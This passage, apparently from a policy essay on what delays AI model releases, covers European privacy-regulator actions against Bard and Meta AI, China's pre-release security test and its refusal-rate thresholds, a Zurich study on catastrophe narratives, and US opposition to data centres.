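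Privacy law has delayed more releases in Europe than the AI Act has. Italy's block on ChatGPT in 2023 was the first well-known example. That June, Google postponed its chatbot Bard in the EU because Ireland's data protection regulator said it had not received enough information about privacy. Google launched Bard there a month later with extra privacy controls. In June 2024, Meta postponed its assistant, Meta AI, in Europe after the same regulator objected to its plan to train models on Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta launched the assistant there in March 2025. That nine-month delay was much longer than the one Washington imposed on GPT-5.6, though Meta could still sell the product outside Europe.

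### China's test before public release

China provides the strongest evidence that social harms, as well as security threats, govern release. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its generative AI service before opening it to the public if the service can influence public opinion. The rules forbid content that threatens the state or contradicts "core socialist values", along with obscenity and harmful false information. Providers must also take steps against discrimination and respect intellectual property.

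In a technical document from February 2024, officials turned these aims into a test. The document lists 31 risks in five groups, including political content, discrimination, commercial violations such as copying, and harm to people's privacy or reputation. The developer must write at least 2,000 test questions and check the model on a sample of at least 1,000. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones. A national standard with similar tests has since replaced the document.

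The requirement has delayed products. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, after receiving approval. Several other Chinese companies opened chatbots the same day, which would be unlikely if each had released its chatbot as soon as it was ready. By the end of 2024, 302 services had registered. Research and internal use are exempt, so the rules limit who can use a model more than they limit what companies build.

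Censorship is plainly the main purpose of China's rules, and its government regards political speech as a security matter. But the rules also cover diffuse harms, since they require developers to test models on questions about discrimination and copying before release, which American developers do not have to do. This weakens the argument that such harms are too vague to test. Officials made them testable by judging a model's answers instead of the damage those answers cause, which is cruder but gives developers a clear pass mark.

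The drawback is that the government controls what models may say. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that American reviews could develop the same way, because an administration that can block a company's revenue can demand concessions. The Center for American Progress similarly fears secret conditions on content. In a country that values free speech, this risk is a good reason to prefer narrow security tests to broad social ones, but it applies less to tests for copying or biased hiring, which would not require a regulator to judge political opinions.

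### Public opinion and data centres

Some critics have argued since 2023 that warnings about catastrophe distract people from harms AI is already causing. If so, that might explain why governments wrote so many rules about weapons and cyberattacks and so few about jobs or misinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the idea in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total in the United States and Britain. They showed some participants headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others headlines about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and others headlines about its benefits. They then asked participants how much various risks worried them.

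The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Participants were also much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe. The experiments were large and preregistered, so this is good evidence against the simplest form of the distraction argument. But they measured how people felt shortly after reading a few headlines. Legislators have limited time, so a bill on cyberattacks could still displace one on hiring even if voters care about both.

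Lack of public worry is a poor explanation for the absence of rules on diffuse harms. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), 73% of Americans were concerned that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good. Nine days after the poll closed, the White House responded to the pressure with a voluntary accord.

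The Straits Times reported that communities across the United States had objected to data centres, the buildings that house the computers for AI, over electricity demand, utility costs and other local effects, and that the backlash was a political problem for Republicans before the elections of 3 November. Asked about it, Trump promised that technology companies would make "massive contributions to communities". Higher electricity bills are a diffuse harm, since each household pays a little more, but they come from particular buildings that usually need local permission. Residents therefore have a power over data centres that they do not have over a chatbot.

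No developer is known to have delayed, restricted or withdrawn a model because of this opposition. Companies train and run current models in existing data centres, and can try to build new ones in another town or country. If enough places refuse, a shortage of computing power could delay later models or make them more expensive to use, but companies would be responding to the shortage rather than to a warning about what the models do.
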